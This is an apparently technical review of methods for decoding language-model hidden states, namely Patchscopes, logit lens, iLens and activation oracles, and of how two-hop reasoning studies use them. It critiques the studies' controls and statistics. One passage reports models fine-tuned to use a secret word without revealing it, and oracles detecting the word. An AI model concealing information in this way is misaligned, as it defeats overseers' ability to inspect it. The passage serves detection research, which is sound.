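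Setting α = 3 did help with some hidden states. At layers 4 and 5, the ordinary reading of the state at "Great" in "Alexander the Great" was "Barack Obama", but the reading with α = 3 was an ancient Greek king. The ordinary reading did not give that answer until layer 6. If the state already represented Alexander at layers 4 and 5, the ordinary reading falsely detected Obama and missed Alexander.

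The comparison between Superscopes and Patchscopes is uneven, however. Jacobi and Niv tried values of α including 1, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, where α = 1 is ordinary Patchscopes, so Superscopes had at least six tries and Patchscopes had one. They counted a description as successful if its cosine similarity from a sentence-embedding model passed 0.3, a threshold they chose based on what they observed. Their software also uses similarity scores to select the best α. They did not test how often an unrelated vector would pass the threshold for at least one of these values.

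Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) treat this kind of search more cautiously in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They tested SelfIE, a method similar to Patchscopes, at five scales and reported its best result as an upper bound. The task was to describe directions in Llama 3.1 8B that already had labels. Its best result was 40.1 out of 100 for similarity to the labels, whereas copying the label of the most similar known direction scored 58.5. A copy of Llama trained for the task scored 76.2.

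### Lucky hits from searching over settings

Trying several scales, layers or samples reduces missed detections, because the setting that works for one state may fail for another, but it also produces more correct answers by chance. Li and colleagues measured how many for the shuffled personas by giving an ordinary Llama as many tries as Patchscopes had, with different random seeds and no hidden state, and again counting any correct answer as a success.

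| Attribute | Patchscopes | No hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 9% | 3% |
| Food | 0% | 0% |
| Drink | 1% | 0% |
| Music genre | 10% | 7% |
| Sport | 24% | 19% |
| Board game | 27% | 19% |

Without this control, the scores for sport and board game look like evidence that Patchscopes read facts from the states. With it, most of the successes look like luck. If a share r of the readings are genuine and the rest succeed at the chance rate F, the overall rate is H = r + (1 − r)F, and therefore

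r = (H − F) / (1 − F)

For sport, this gives (0.24 − 0.19) / 0.81, or about 6% genuine readings instead of 24%. The 6% may still be too high, because the control model tended to give wordy answers that got to the point only after the 20-token limit.

A control without a hidden state measures how often the prompt and the model's knowledge produce the answer by themselves, but not what happens when a state that lacks the answer is inserted. Suppose Patchscopes returns "Lennon" for the state at "Imagine" from three of 40 insertion layers. If states from other song titles also return "Lennon" from at least one layer, the result is little evidence that the state at "Imagine" contains "Lennon". A random vector would be too weak a control, since it may produce gibberish and never name a musician.

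A stricter control is to decode the states from 100 questions with the full search and score each result against the answer to a different question of the same type. The success rate on these mismatched pairs is an estimate of F that includes the effects of the prompt, the search and generic content such as "a famous musician". Real and mismatched pairs must use the same number of layers, scales and samples. Choosing the best settings on one set of questions and testing them on another would reduce the need for a search.

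A hidden state can contain information about a word even when the prompt is unrelated to it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to use a secret word, such as "moon", without revealing it. Linear probes on the hidden states identified each copy's word with nearly perfect accuracy, even on unrelated requests. The probes may have detected differences between the copies rather than the word itself, but a researcher who used these states as controls, assuming they didn't contain the word, would risk mistaking real traces of it for chance results.

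Requiring repeated success is a stricter test than accepting any single success. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims in their descriptions were more likely to be true if they recurred across several adjacent tokens. False claims often had the right theme but the wrong details, such as naming a king who belonged to the dynasty the text discussed but was not mentioned in it. Repetition does not prove a claim, however, because a systematic bias can produce the same mistake at every token.

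Another option is to list the possible answers and compare their scores. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) tested this on activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. On a secret-word task with four oracles, scoring each candidate was more accurate than the other four methods tested, and its confidence best separated right answers from wrong ones. For the state at "Imagine", this would mean comparing the scores of "Lennon", "Bowie" and other musicians at fixed settings instead of waiting for the model to generate "Lennon".

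### Descriptions that only restate the input

A description can be accurate and still give a researcher no information beyond what was in the first prompt. To test for this, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct the input text from a single hidden state at layer 15 of Llama. A second model then answered the attribute questions from the reconstructed text, without access to the state. This method beat Patchscopes on all six tasks when Patchscopes used the same layer and a single insertion layer. For example, it named 42% of currencies correctly, compared with 11% for Patchscopes. When Patchscopes was tested at every insertion layer, it did clearly better on athletes' sports and positions and on constellations, but not on the other three tasks.

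The state therefore holds enough of the input for a knowledgeable model to answer many of these questions without any facts that the first model retrieved. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* finds the same problem in trained decoders and calls it *text inversion*. It attributes many of the oracles' apparent successes to paraphrasing nearby text, and some to the oracles' own knowledge. The oracles also gave vague answers, and invented details when pressed to be specific. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes to reduce such errors by feeding in states from several layers and positions, increasing the states' magnitude and improving the training data.

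There is also evidence that trained decoders can recover information that is not in the input text. *Activation Oracles* reports that they can recover biographical facts and harmful tendencies that fine-tuning put into a model. Bersia and Gaintseva's secret words provide a stricter test, because some of their prompts made the model produce uninformative text. An oracle trained only on states from the original Qwen model still often recovered the secret word from the copies that gave hints on other prompts.

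However, training a decoder on the model it is meant to read can make the decoder less accurate. For the copies that gave hints and had trained only on the secret-word game, the original oracle named the word in 94% of cases. Oracles trained on a copy with a different word named it in 71%, and those trained on a copy with the same word in 35%. A probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to report it, so the errors came from the decoder and not from information missing in the states.

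## What did the two-hop study find when it used both methods?

Biran and colleagues used Patchscopes to locate where a model represents the bridge entity and the answer entity, and sublayer projection to identify which sublayers promote the word it outputs. They concluded that models answer two-hop questions in sequence. For the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", early layers identify Lennon at "Imagine", middle layers carry the information to "is", and later layers retrieve Ono there. When a model answers a question about each fact correctly but fails the two-hop question, they suspect that it identifies Lennon too late, at a depth where the remaining layers no longer hold the fact about his marriage. However, they rarely used both methods to look for the same word in the same vector, so the results contain little direct evidence on whether the methods agree.

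### The questions and the two test sets

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They chose well-documented entities as bridges and joined two facts about each. They checked for shortcuts by leaving either the song or "the performer of" out of the question, and these checks eliminated 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. The six models were Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters), Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion) and Pythia (6.9 and 12 billion).

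For each model, they then drew two sets of questions. The *correct* set contains questions that the model answers correctly and for which it also completes the first hop ("The performer of Imagine is"). The *incorrect* set contains questions that it gets wrong although it completes both hops separately. They took up to 100 questions per type of bridge entity for the correct set and up to 50 for the incorrect set, which left 172 to 656 correct and 202 to 595 incorrect questions per model. These limits make the mix of entity types more even than in the full dataset, so the percentages below may differ from those for a random sample of questions.

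### What each method read

| Purpose | Method | What it read | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the first hop | Patchscopes | Hidden states at "Imagine" | Lennon |
| Locate the second hop | Patchscopes | Hidden states at "is" | Ono |
| Find what promotes the output | Projection | Sublayer updates at "is" | First token of the model's own output |
| Check that information reaches "is" | Patchscopes | Hidden states at "is" | Lennon |
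| | Projection | Sublayer updates at "is" | Lennon |
| | Attention knockout | Attention from "Imagine" to "is" | A changed answer |

For Patchscopes, they used a version of the entity description prompt that repeats each name, as in "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", so that the second run would begin by naming the entity. They inserted the state from each layer into every layer of the second run and sampled three continuations each time. One position in a 32-layer model produced 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 texts, and one in the 80-layer Llama 3 70B produced 19,200. They counted a question as a success if any of these texts named the entity.

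Projection had far fewer chances than Patchscopes to detect the token in question. A 32-layer model has 32 attention updates and 32 MLP updates at the last token, and an update counted only if the token in question ranked first in its projection.

### Where Patchscopes found the two entities

The table gives the percentage of questions in which Patchscopes found each entity, with the correct set before the slash and the incorrect set after it.

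| Model | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at "is" | Answer at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56 / 41 | 41 / 36 | 73 / 47 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49 / 48 | 34 / 37 | 71 / 33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46 / 46 | 37 / 25 | 74 / 40 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63 / 57 | 46 / 46 | 86 / 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75 / 78 | 75 / 67 | 80 / 65 |
| Pythia 12B | 73 / 61 | 66 / 42 | 77 / 52 |

In the correct set, the answer column is a rare case where we know part of what a state contains. The model outputs "Yoko" directly from its last hidden state at "is", so that state must favour "Yoko". Patchscopes still failed to find the answer in 14% to 29% of these questions, which Biran and colleagues attribute to approximations in decoding. This failure rate is surprisingly high, because one of the settings inserts the last state at the last layer, which reproduces the model's own next-token probabilities. Random sampling may explain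 some of the misses. Others may involve names that span several tokens, since the inspection prompt influences every token after the first.

There is no such check on the bridge entity. Patchscopes did not find the bridge entity at "Imagine" in 25% to 54% of correctly answered questions. In some of these cases Patchscopes may have missed Lennon, and in others the hidden state may not have contained him because the model took a shortcut.

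For Llama 2 13B, Patchscopes' successful readings of the bridge entity at "Imagine" came from two groups of layers, early and late. In the early layers, the entity was not among the top tokens of a vocabulary projection. In the late layers, Patchscopes succeeded almost only when it inserted the state after the final layer, which is roughly the same as using a logit lens. The Patchscopes totals therefore include some readings that amount to vocabulary projection.

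The next table gives the average layer at which each method first succeeded on the correct set.

| Model (layers) | Bridge at "Imagine" | Bridge at "is" | Answer at "is" | Attention promotes output | MLP promotes output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 15.3 | 16.2 | 24.7 | 25.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 18.2 | 16.9 | 32.0 | 33.1 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 26.7 | 27.8 |
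| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 35.2 | 30.7 | 56.3 | 68.0 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 11.4 | 14.1 | 21.8 | 20.5 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 22.2 | 22.4 |

In all six models, the bridge entity appeared at "Imagine" before the answer appeared at "is", by 3.6 to 9.2 layers on average. This is the main evidence for a sequential computation. But in Llama 2 13B and both Llama 3 models, the bridge entity appeared at "is" later than the answer on average, which is unexpected if the model uses Lennon at that position to find Ono. The averages are inconclusive because each covers only the questions in which Patchscopes found that entity, and these may be different questions for the bridge entity and the answer.

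The evidence that failures come from a late first hop is weaker. In four models, the bridge entity first appeared 0.2 to 3.0 layers later in the incorrect set than in the correct set, but in the other two it appeared slightly earlier.

### Which updates promoted the output

Projection gave much lower percentages. Again, the correct set comes before the slash.

| Model | Attention updates | MLP updates |
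|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25.5 / 14.8 | 33.2 / 28.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.8 / 14.2 | 68.5 / 51.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.7 / 25.3 | 17.6 / 11.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.9 / 21.8 | 48.1 / 36.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.5 / 28.2 | 36.4 / 33.6 |
| Pythia 12B | 27.9 / 43.2 | 38.9 / 47.0 |

On correctly answered questions, MLP updates ranked the output first more often than attention updates did in every model. Biran and colleagues infer from this that MLPs play the larger role in producing the final word. The earlier GPT-2 experiment on single facts found the opposite, so the balance may depend on the model or the kind of question.

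Many updates can each raise "Yoko" a little without any of them ranking it first, so the low figures do not mean that nothing promoted the answer. In Llama 3 8B, the updates together produced every correct answer, but at most 27.3% of those answers had any single update that ranked the output first. That maximum assumes the attention and MLP successes never fell on the same question.

The methods also detect the answer at different depths. Patchscopes found it 6 to 37 layers before the first MLP promotion, on average. Early states may represent Ono in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot yet decode. Or they may represent only Lennon and the request for a spouse, with Patchscopes' second run computing Ono from them. The study has no test that distinguishes these possibilities.

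### Right answers inside wrong responses

When the models answered incorrectly, Patchscopes still found the correct answer entity at "is" in 33% to 65% of cases. One explanation is that the state represented Ono but the model output another word because it had a higher score. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) provides some support for this. It tested Llama 2 7B on 568 questions from the same dataset in which all three entities are people, reworded as in "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The model answered 52.3% correctly and gave the bridge entity, here Mozart's mother, for 42.4%.

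Yu and colleagues traced these errors to the position of the first relation, here "mother", where the hidden states in late layers favour the mother's name. This position has a much stronger influence in failed cases than in successful ones. When the model extracts late-layer information from this position, at around layer 28 of 32, it activates some of the parameters that store her spouse but raises the mother's own score even more, so the right answer can be present and still score lower than her name. They say that their results partly agree with the hypothesis of Biran and colleagues, because the information arrives late, but the late layers are not missing the knowledge for the second hop.

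The other explanation is that the hidden state encoded Lennon but not Ono, and the model added Ono during Patchscopes' second run. This could happen on every question in the incorrect set, because the set includes only questions for which the model knew both facts. Sampling thousands of texts per position makes it more likely that at least one will contain such a completion.

Projection cannot help decide between the two explanations, because the study did not use it to look for Ono in the incorrect set. If the model wrongly answered "John", the study counted projection as successful when an update promoted "John", so the two methods were used to look for different words.

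### Pooling three tests

The study comes closest to combining the methods when it tests whether information travels from "Imagine" to "is". It counts a question if at least one of three methods gives a positive result: Patchscopes finds the bridge entity at "is", projection ranks it first in some update there, or *attention knockout* changes the output. Knockout blocks "is" from attending to "Imagine" in a window of seven layers by setting the relevant attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax.

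The table compares the pooled percentages with those from Patchscopes alone.

| Model | Correct: Patchscopes | Correct: any of three | Incorrect: Patchscopes | Incorrect: any of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41 | 86 | 36 | 95 |
| Llama 2 13B | 34 | 82 | 37 | 71 |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 78 | 25 | 83 |
| Llama 3 70B | 46 | 90 | 46 | 94 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75 | 97 | 67 | 95 |
| Pythia 12B | 66 | 94 | 42 | 94 |

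A question counts toward the pooled range of 71% to 97% if at least one of the three methods finds something, so the range does not measure how often the methods agree. Biran and colleagues do not report knockout and projection separately, so readers cannot tell which of the two added, for example, the 58 percentage points for Llama 3 8B's incorrect answers.

Knockout is also less specific than the other two. Blocking attention to "Imagine" hides everything at that position, including the song title. If the answer changes, it depended on some information from that position, but not necessarily on the information that the performer is Lennon.

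The test was also easier to pass on incorrect questions, where any change in the generated text counted, than on correct ones, where the knockout had to make the answer wrong. This could explain why the pooled rate is higher for incorrect answers in three models. It could also affect the study's conclusion that information moves to the last position earlier when the model fails. The first detection was earlier in five of the six models (layer 20 instead of 29 in Llama 3 70B), but a looser criterion would tend to produce earlier detections even if the information moved at the same layer in both sets.

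### The two defences

Biran and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that methods for decoding hidden states and updates are only approximations, but they believe this does not undermine their findings. They say that using several techniques, "such as both Patchscopes and sublayer projections", "helps alleviate this concern", and that their experiments are "generally designed to give positive signals that result in lower bound results".

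The idea behind the lower bound is that a decoder may miss an entity that is there. If Patchscopes finds the intermediate entity, such as Lennon at "Imagine", in 46% of questions, the true share should be at least 46%. This holds only if false detections don't outnumber misses.

The study does not report, even in its appendices, how often both methods, one method or neither succeeded on the same question, or how often Patchscopes named an entity when given a state from an unrelated question. These figures would help to test either defence. The appendices contain technical details, plots of the layers at which each stage first appeared, and heat-maps of successful layer pairs for all six models.

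### Back-patching

To test whether the first hop comes too late, Biran and colleagues used *back-patching*, which gives the model another chance to use its early layers. They recorded a hidden state from a later layer, ran the same question again, and inserted the state at the same position in an earlier layer. For example, the state at "Imagine" after layer 15 might replace the one after layer 5. If the state already represents Lennon, layers 6 onwards can process it again, and the model may find his spouse in time.

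The table gives the percentage of incorrect questions for which at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

| Model | State at "Imagine" | State at "is" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41 | 42 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32 | 36 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39 | 47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57 | 58 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66 | 56 |
| Pythia 12B | 63 | 62 |

This experiment doesn't depend on a decoder, so it avoids the problem of false readings. But it does involve another search, because a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and a question counts as repaired if any of them works. Biran and colleagues also report that 100% of correctly answered questions remained correct under the same rule. This shows that each question has at least one harmless pair, not that back-patching is harmless in general. They describe back-patching as an analysis method that isn't yet practical for answering questions,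 because nobody knows in advance which pair to use.

The experiment resembles the two-hop correction in *Patchscopes*, where moving a state into layers 6 to 16 worked best. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that inserting it later fails because the model has already processed the second relation and copied the result to the last position. *Auto-Patching* (2025) always moved states back five layers, and accuracy peaked when the states came from around layers 10 to 12.

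Testing whether a repair depends on the content of the inserted state requires a control. *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (Serval, 2026) compared back-patching with inserting a state from a different prompt, using two-step weekday arithmetic in the 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3. In one comparison, back-patching scored 36.7% and the control 29.0%. The best pair of layers was also unstable, and Serval considers it an unreliable sign of where the second hop takes place. Weekday questions have only seven possible answers, so lucky repairs should be much more common there than in questions about spouses. Still, a control on the original questions might show that a good part of the 32% to 66% did not depend on the content of the inserted state.

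Back-patching with one fixed choice of layers also did poorly in a related setting. In *Too Late to Recall*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) studied models that process images and text. These models have to recognise an object in a picture before they can recall a fact about it. For each of three such models, they took 100 questions that the model got wrong but the text-only model it was built on got right. Back-patching blocks of 11 layers recovered 13% on average. Copying early MLP outputs from the text-only model recovered 35% at a chosen position and 16% at a random one.

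Venhoff and colleagues nevertheless support the idea of a late first hop. In the three models, linear probes could identify the pictured object well only from the middle or late layers, whereas in two models that lost little factual recall, they succeeded from the early layers on. The text-only models recall facts using early MLPs at the entity's name, and recognizing the object late bypasses those MLPs.

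### Does the second hop come too late?

Inserting the bridge entity itself gives more direct evidence. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) recorded a model's hidden state for the entity in the sentence "This is about [entity]" and inserted it at the end of the first-hop description in a two-hop question. Inserting it in layers 2 to 10 of Qwen2.5-7B and 6 to 12 of Qwen3-8B raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%, but inserting it in late layers failed. Naming the entity outright gave 22–34%.

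Shi also tested controls in models fine-tuned on new facts, such as a person's new country. These models could state the new fact but answered only about 21% to 28% of the two-hop questions that depended on it. Replacing the bridge state with the model's own representation of the new entity raised this to 35% to 55%. Using the old entity or an unrelated one instead gave at most 20%, so the repair depended on what the state represented. In the fine-tuned models, the entity had failed to form properly at the bridge position, which is a different fault from forming too late.

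A small model trained from scratch shows why later layers might be unable to complete the second hop. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on two-hop questions about some of them. Using a logit lens, they found the bridge entity at the first relation by layer 5 and the answer at the second relation in later layers. The model learned to answer new questions whose second fact had already been used as a second hop in training, but never those whose second fact it had seen only by itself.

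For single facts, the hidden state after layer 5 already represented the answer, and a linear map could predict the final state from it almost perfectly. Zhang and colleagues infer that the upper layers had learned to convert an answer into output, but not to look up a new fact from an intermediate entity. When they made the upper four layers share weights with the lower four, the model succeeded on all kinds of question. Sharing weights has a similar effect to back-patching, because the intermediate entity goes through the fact-retrieving layers again.

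*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) traces the same kind of failure to a mismatch between an entity as output and the same entity as input. To fix it, the paper adds training examples in which the model repeats the entity. Results from these small models make the hypothesis plausible, but pretraining data contains facts in many more combinations, and pretrained models may store them in more layers.

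### Disputes about the order and about shortcuts

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Patchscopes procedure on GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, with questions of two to four hops. Its two-hop averages agree with those of Biran and colleagues. In Llama 3, the bridge entity appeared at the subject ("Imagine" in the running example) at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer appeared at the last token at layer 10.1 on average.

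The order in which the entities appeared varied between individual questions. Among the 258 two-hop questions for which Patchscopes found both entities in Llama 3, the answer appeared before the bridge entity in 37%. The share rose to 46% with three hops and 70% with four. Liu and colleagues argue that models do not generally resolve hops one after another. They think the context at the last token can make an answer available directly, and deeper attention layers then select among the candidates. They interpret back-patching as strengthening this early recall rather than giving a sequential process more time.

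False detections could also produce some of this disorder. Liu and colleagues note that readings from shallow layers can be random and may include a frequent entity, such as a country, by coincidence. A measure based on the *first* success is especially sensitive to this. If each early layer had a 3% chance of a false hit, at least one of the first ten would have one in 26% of questions. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question across the dataset, the average inversion on four-hop questions in Llama 3 shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2. The averages in the original study also depend on the first success, so they have the same weakness.

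Patchscopes also often found the answer entity at the subject. In Llama 3's two-hop questions, it first appeared there at layer 5.2 on average. Biran and colleagues did not look for it there. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the state at "Imagine" can draw on the whole request, so the model could in principle identify the answer, Yoko Ono, before it reaches "is". Alternatively, the answer may be produced during the Patchscopes decoding. Either possibility complicates the claim that the second hop takes place at the last token.

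Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, object that Biran and colleagues overlook shortcuts, which are direct associations between the subject and the answer. The objection is somewhat too strong, since asking for "The spouse of Imagine" is meant to detect them. But a model might not answer "Ono" to such an odd phrase even if it has learned to associate her with the song.

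Yang and colleagues instead kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared together in 4.8 billion documents, and removed those that models could guess. Models combined known facts about a third as often on these questions as on comparable unfiltered ones. GPT-4o did so 84.5% of the time when the bridge entity was a country and 5.7% when it was a year. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) likewise tested this ability in a controlled pretraining experiment, using questions that ask for a birth year by way of an unnamed person. The ability barely emerged in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens.

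If shortcuts remain in Biran and colleagues' correct set, in some of the questions where Patchscopes found no bridge entity at "Imagine", it did not miss one.

Yang and colleagues also used Patchscopes on Mistral 7B. They found bridge entities more often when the entities were countries than when they were years, and models also answered the country questions better. They replaced "Syria" in the inspection prompt with the video game "StarCraft" because a country among the examples could contaminate the readings, but the new prompt still contains "American" and "South Korean". Like Biran and colleagues, they interpret the success rate as a lower bound on how often the model represents the entity. But the second run in Patchscopes is probably more likely to mention the right country by chance than the right year, so part of the difference between countries and years may come from the method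 itself.

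## Do the two methods fail on the same cases?

The two-hop study rarely used both methods to look for the same word. A better test applies both methods to the same hidden states and checks each reading against an intermediate concept the experimenter expects. The iLens benchmark does this with five kinds of text task, and the ranking of the methods changes from task to task. However, it reports only averages, and counting the cases where both methods fail requires item-by-item results, which are much rarer.

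### A reader between projection and Patchscopes

Take the state at "Imagine" after layer 10 of a 40-layer model. iLens runs it through layers 11 to 40 with a mask that lets the position attend only to itself. As Banayeeanzade and colleagues explain, a softmax over one position always gives a weight of 1, so each attention head returns that position's own value vector, and the match between queries and keys no longer matters. At each layer k, the running vector v changes in two steps:

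u = v + λₖ · Attn(norm(v))

v′ = u + λₖ · MLP(norm(u))

After the last layer, iLens applies the usual final normalisation and unembedding matrix. The factor λₖ is 1 up to 80% of the model's depth and then falls linearly to 0.01. In the example, layers 11 to 32 add their full updates, layer 36 adds about half of its update, and layer 40 adds 1%.

Setting every λₖ in iLens to 0 would leave the state unchanged and give the logit lens. Removing the mask and adding an inspection prompt would give something close to Patchscopes. iLens therefore provides the non-linear translation that vocabulary projection lacks, without the other words that can leak into a Patchscopes reading.

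But like Patchscopes, it can return more than the state contained, because the MLPs in the remaining layers can still add information stored in the model's weights. This is less likely than with an inspection prompt designed to elicit a fact directly. The model also doesn't usually attend to only one position, so the later vectors may not resemble those of an ordinary run, as Banayeeanzade and colleagues acknowledge.

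Without damping of the late layers, iLens predicted the next token better but recovered fewer of the expected concepts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues compared several thresholds on the benchmark tasks, so the 80% threshold may suit those tasks slightly better than new ones.

### The text benchmark

The five tasks come from the work that introduced the Jacobian lens:

- **Typo:** a sentence ends with a misspelled word, and the reader should find the correct spelling at its last fragment.
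- **Multilingual:** the prompt is in another language, such as "Lo opuesto de grande es" (Spanish for "The opposite of big is"), and the expected concepts include English equivalents.
- **Multi-hop:** "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" should involve Mars.
- **Order of operations:** (2 + 3) × 4 should involve the intermediate result 5 and the multiplication still to come.
- **Dual task:** the model works out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, and the expected concepts include nine and seven.

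Each task has 50 examples. A reading succeeds if the ten highest-scoring tokens include an expected word in any of several single-token spellings. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call the score Pass@10 and average it over all layers except the last. A score of 25% could therefore mean that a method found every concept in a quarter of the layers, or a quarter of the concepts in every layer. The score is also not strictly a detection rate, because the hidden state at an early layer may not contain the concept yet.

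The table gives the scores for Qwen3.5-9B. The embedding lens, an additional baseline, ranks tokens by how closely their *input* embeddings match the state.

| Task | Logit lens | Embedding lens | Jacobian lens | Patchscopes | iLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 13.1 | 82.1 | 18.3 | 1.1 | 15.6 |
| Multilingual | 20.4 | 2.4 | 33.7 | 19.5 | 33.4 |
| Multi-hop | 11.3 | 3.1 | 24.5 | 8.7 | 30.3 |
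| Order of operations | 30.3 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 62.0 | 32.3 |
| Dual task | 6.1 | 7.2 | 15.4 | 28.4 | 18.2 |
| Average | 16.2 | 19.0 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 25.9 |

On average, iLens scores slightly higher than Patchscopes and the Jacobian lens, but no method scores highest on every task. The logit lens and Patchscopes both do poorly on the multi-hop questions, which are the most similar to the Lennon example. With 50 examples, the standard error of a score near 10% can be as large as 4 percentage points, so the gap between 11.3% and 8.7% could easily be due to chance.

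These scores are far below the 46% to 75% that Patchscopes reached for bridge entities at "Imagine" in the two-hop study. They are lower partly because each method is used here for one reading per layer, instead of a search over thousands of texts, and because the score is averaged over layers.

A single task can strongly affect an average over tasks. Without the order-of-operations task, Patchscopes would average 14.4, close to the logit lens at 12.7 and well below the Jacobian lens at 23.0 and iLens at 24.4. Patchscopes clearly beat the logit lens in the next-token experiment by Ghandeharioun and colleagues, but these results show that its lead does not extend to expected concepts in general.

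The benchmark leaves out the tuned lens, partly because its training favours the model's final output over intermediate concepts. Gurnee and colleagues had also found that it recovered intermediate concepts less well than the logit lens or the Jacobian lens.

### Do the differences hold in other models?

The two methods fail on some of the same cases. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested 18 language models and highlight five. In all five, the logit lens scores higher than Patchscopes on typos and multilingual prompts but lower on order of operations. On multi-hop questions, both methods score between 5% and 15% in every model, and neither is consistently ahead. Patchscopes scores higher on the dual task in four models, but in Gemma 3 12B it scores 13.1 and the logit lens scores 22.9.

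iLens has the best average in four of the five models. The exception is Qwen3-4B, where Patchscopes averages 22.9 and iLens 19.7. On multi-hop questions, the Jacobian lens does better than iLens in Qwen3.5-27B (30.9 against 26.8) and OLMo 3 7B (18.4 against 12.3). The embedding lens shows how much a method can depend on the model. Its score on typos was 89.2 in OLMo and 0.1 in Gemma.

Patchscopes' lead on order of operations looks suspicious. It scored 62.0, 62.0 and 61.9 on Qwen models with 9, 27 and 4 billion parameters. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also measured the depth at which each method first succeeded on each example, as a percentage of the model's total depth, and assigned 100% if it never did. Patchscopes averaged 39.9%, 39.0% and 39.7% on these models. Both sets of figures are almost exactly what we would expect if Patchscopes succeeded at every layer on 31 of the 50 problems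 and never succeeded on the other 19.

A state after the first layer is unlikely to hold the result of a calculation, so most of this score probably comes from the second run. The inspection prompt is described only as the Patchscopes default. If this was the token identity prompt, its example "135->135" could make digits likely whatever the inserted state contains. A method that always returned the ten digits would find every single-digit intermediate result, and Pass@10 would not penalise it for the other nine. Decoding states from unrelated prompts in the same way would show whether digits appear regardless of the state.

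The near-zero scores on typos may also be due more to the setup than to Patchscopes in general. All the scores use only the next token, and some inspection prompts make the model output something else first, such as the arrow in "cat->cat". With a different prompt, Patchscopes can read many words that the model receives in fragments.

### What reversals and averages can establish

The success rates on individual tasks show that the two methods don't always fail on the same cases, where a case is one example at one layer. If the logit lens succeeds in 13.1% of cases and Patchscopes in 1.1%, then the logit lens succeeds where Patchscopes fails in at least 12.0% of cases. On order of operations, Patchscopes succeeds where the logit lens fails in at least 31.7% of cases, although many of those successes may be false detections.

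But when the two scores are similar, we can infer very little from them about how many cases both methods fail on. On the multi-hop questions in Qwen3.5-9B, the logit lens succeeded in 11.3% of cases and Patchscopes in 8.7%. The following table shows three ways the failures could overlap given these scores.

| Possible pattern | Both succeed | Logit lens only | Patchscopes only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
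| Largest possible overlap | 8.7 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 88.7 |
| Independent successes | 1.0 | 10.3 | 7.7 | 81.0 |
| No overlap | 0.0 | 11.3 | 8.7 | 80.0 |

The published averages fit all three rows equally well. In the first row, Patchscopes adds no successes to those of the logit lens. In the last row, accepting a success from either method raises the share from 11.3% to 20.0%.

Even in a table of individual results, the "neither" column would combine shared errors, where both methods missed a concept that the state contained, with correct readings, where the state didn't contain it. Pooling early and late layers makes this worse, because both methods will usually fail to find the concept in the earliest layers, where there may be nothing to find.

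The benchmark also covers only hidden states, not sublayer updates. The logit lens uses the same matrix as the sublayer projections in the two-hop study, but a hidden state and an update at the same layer are different vectors. Patchscopes might fail on a state for reasons unrelated to why a projection fails on an update.

### One count of the overlap

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the logit lens and Patchscopes to the same items in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a study of when a model settles on an answer while writing out its reasoning. They split each piece of reasoning into steps and tested whether the hidden state at the end of a step already favoured the correct final answer. The comparison with Patchscopes covered 8,864 steps from three models and seven sets of questions.

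| Result | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| The methods agree | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Only Patchscopes detects the answer | 24.4% | 23.8% |
| Only the logit lens detects the answer | 0.0% | 1.5% |

Li, Yang and colleagues conclude that the logit lens is conservative. It almost never detects the answer when Patchscopes does not. When only Patchscopes detects the answer, they interpret this as the logit lens missing an answer that is present in the hidden state.

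The middle-layer figures are weaker support for this conclusion than they seem. The 75.6% combines steps on which both methods found the answer with steps on which neither did. If the logit lens never detected the answer in the middle layers, Patchscopes would have had no detections to contradict, so the 0.0% would follow automatically and the 75.6% would be the share of steps on which Patchscopes also found nothing. This may be close to what happened, since in Llama 3.1 8B, more than 80% of the rise in the answer's probability took place in the last 13% of the layers for 12 of the 14 configurations tested.

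The steps where only Patchscopes detects the answer are also ambiguous, because the second run could have worked out the answer from a state that held only the information in the question, or guessed the right letter on a multiple-choice question. Li, Yang and colleagues know the correct answer to each question, but not whether the state contained it at a given step.

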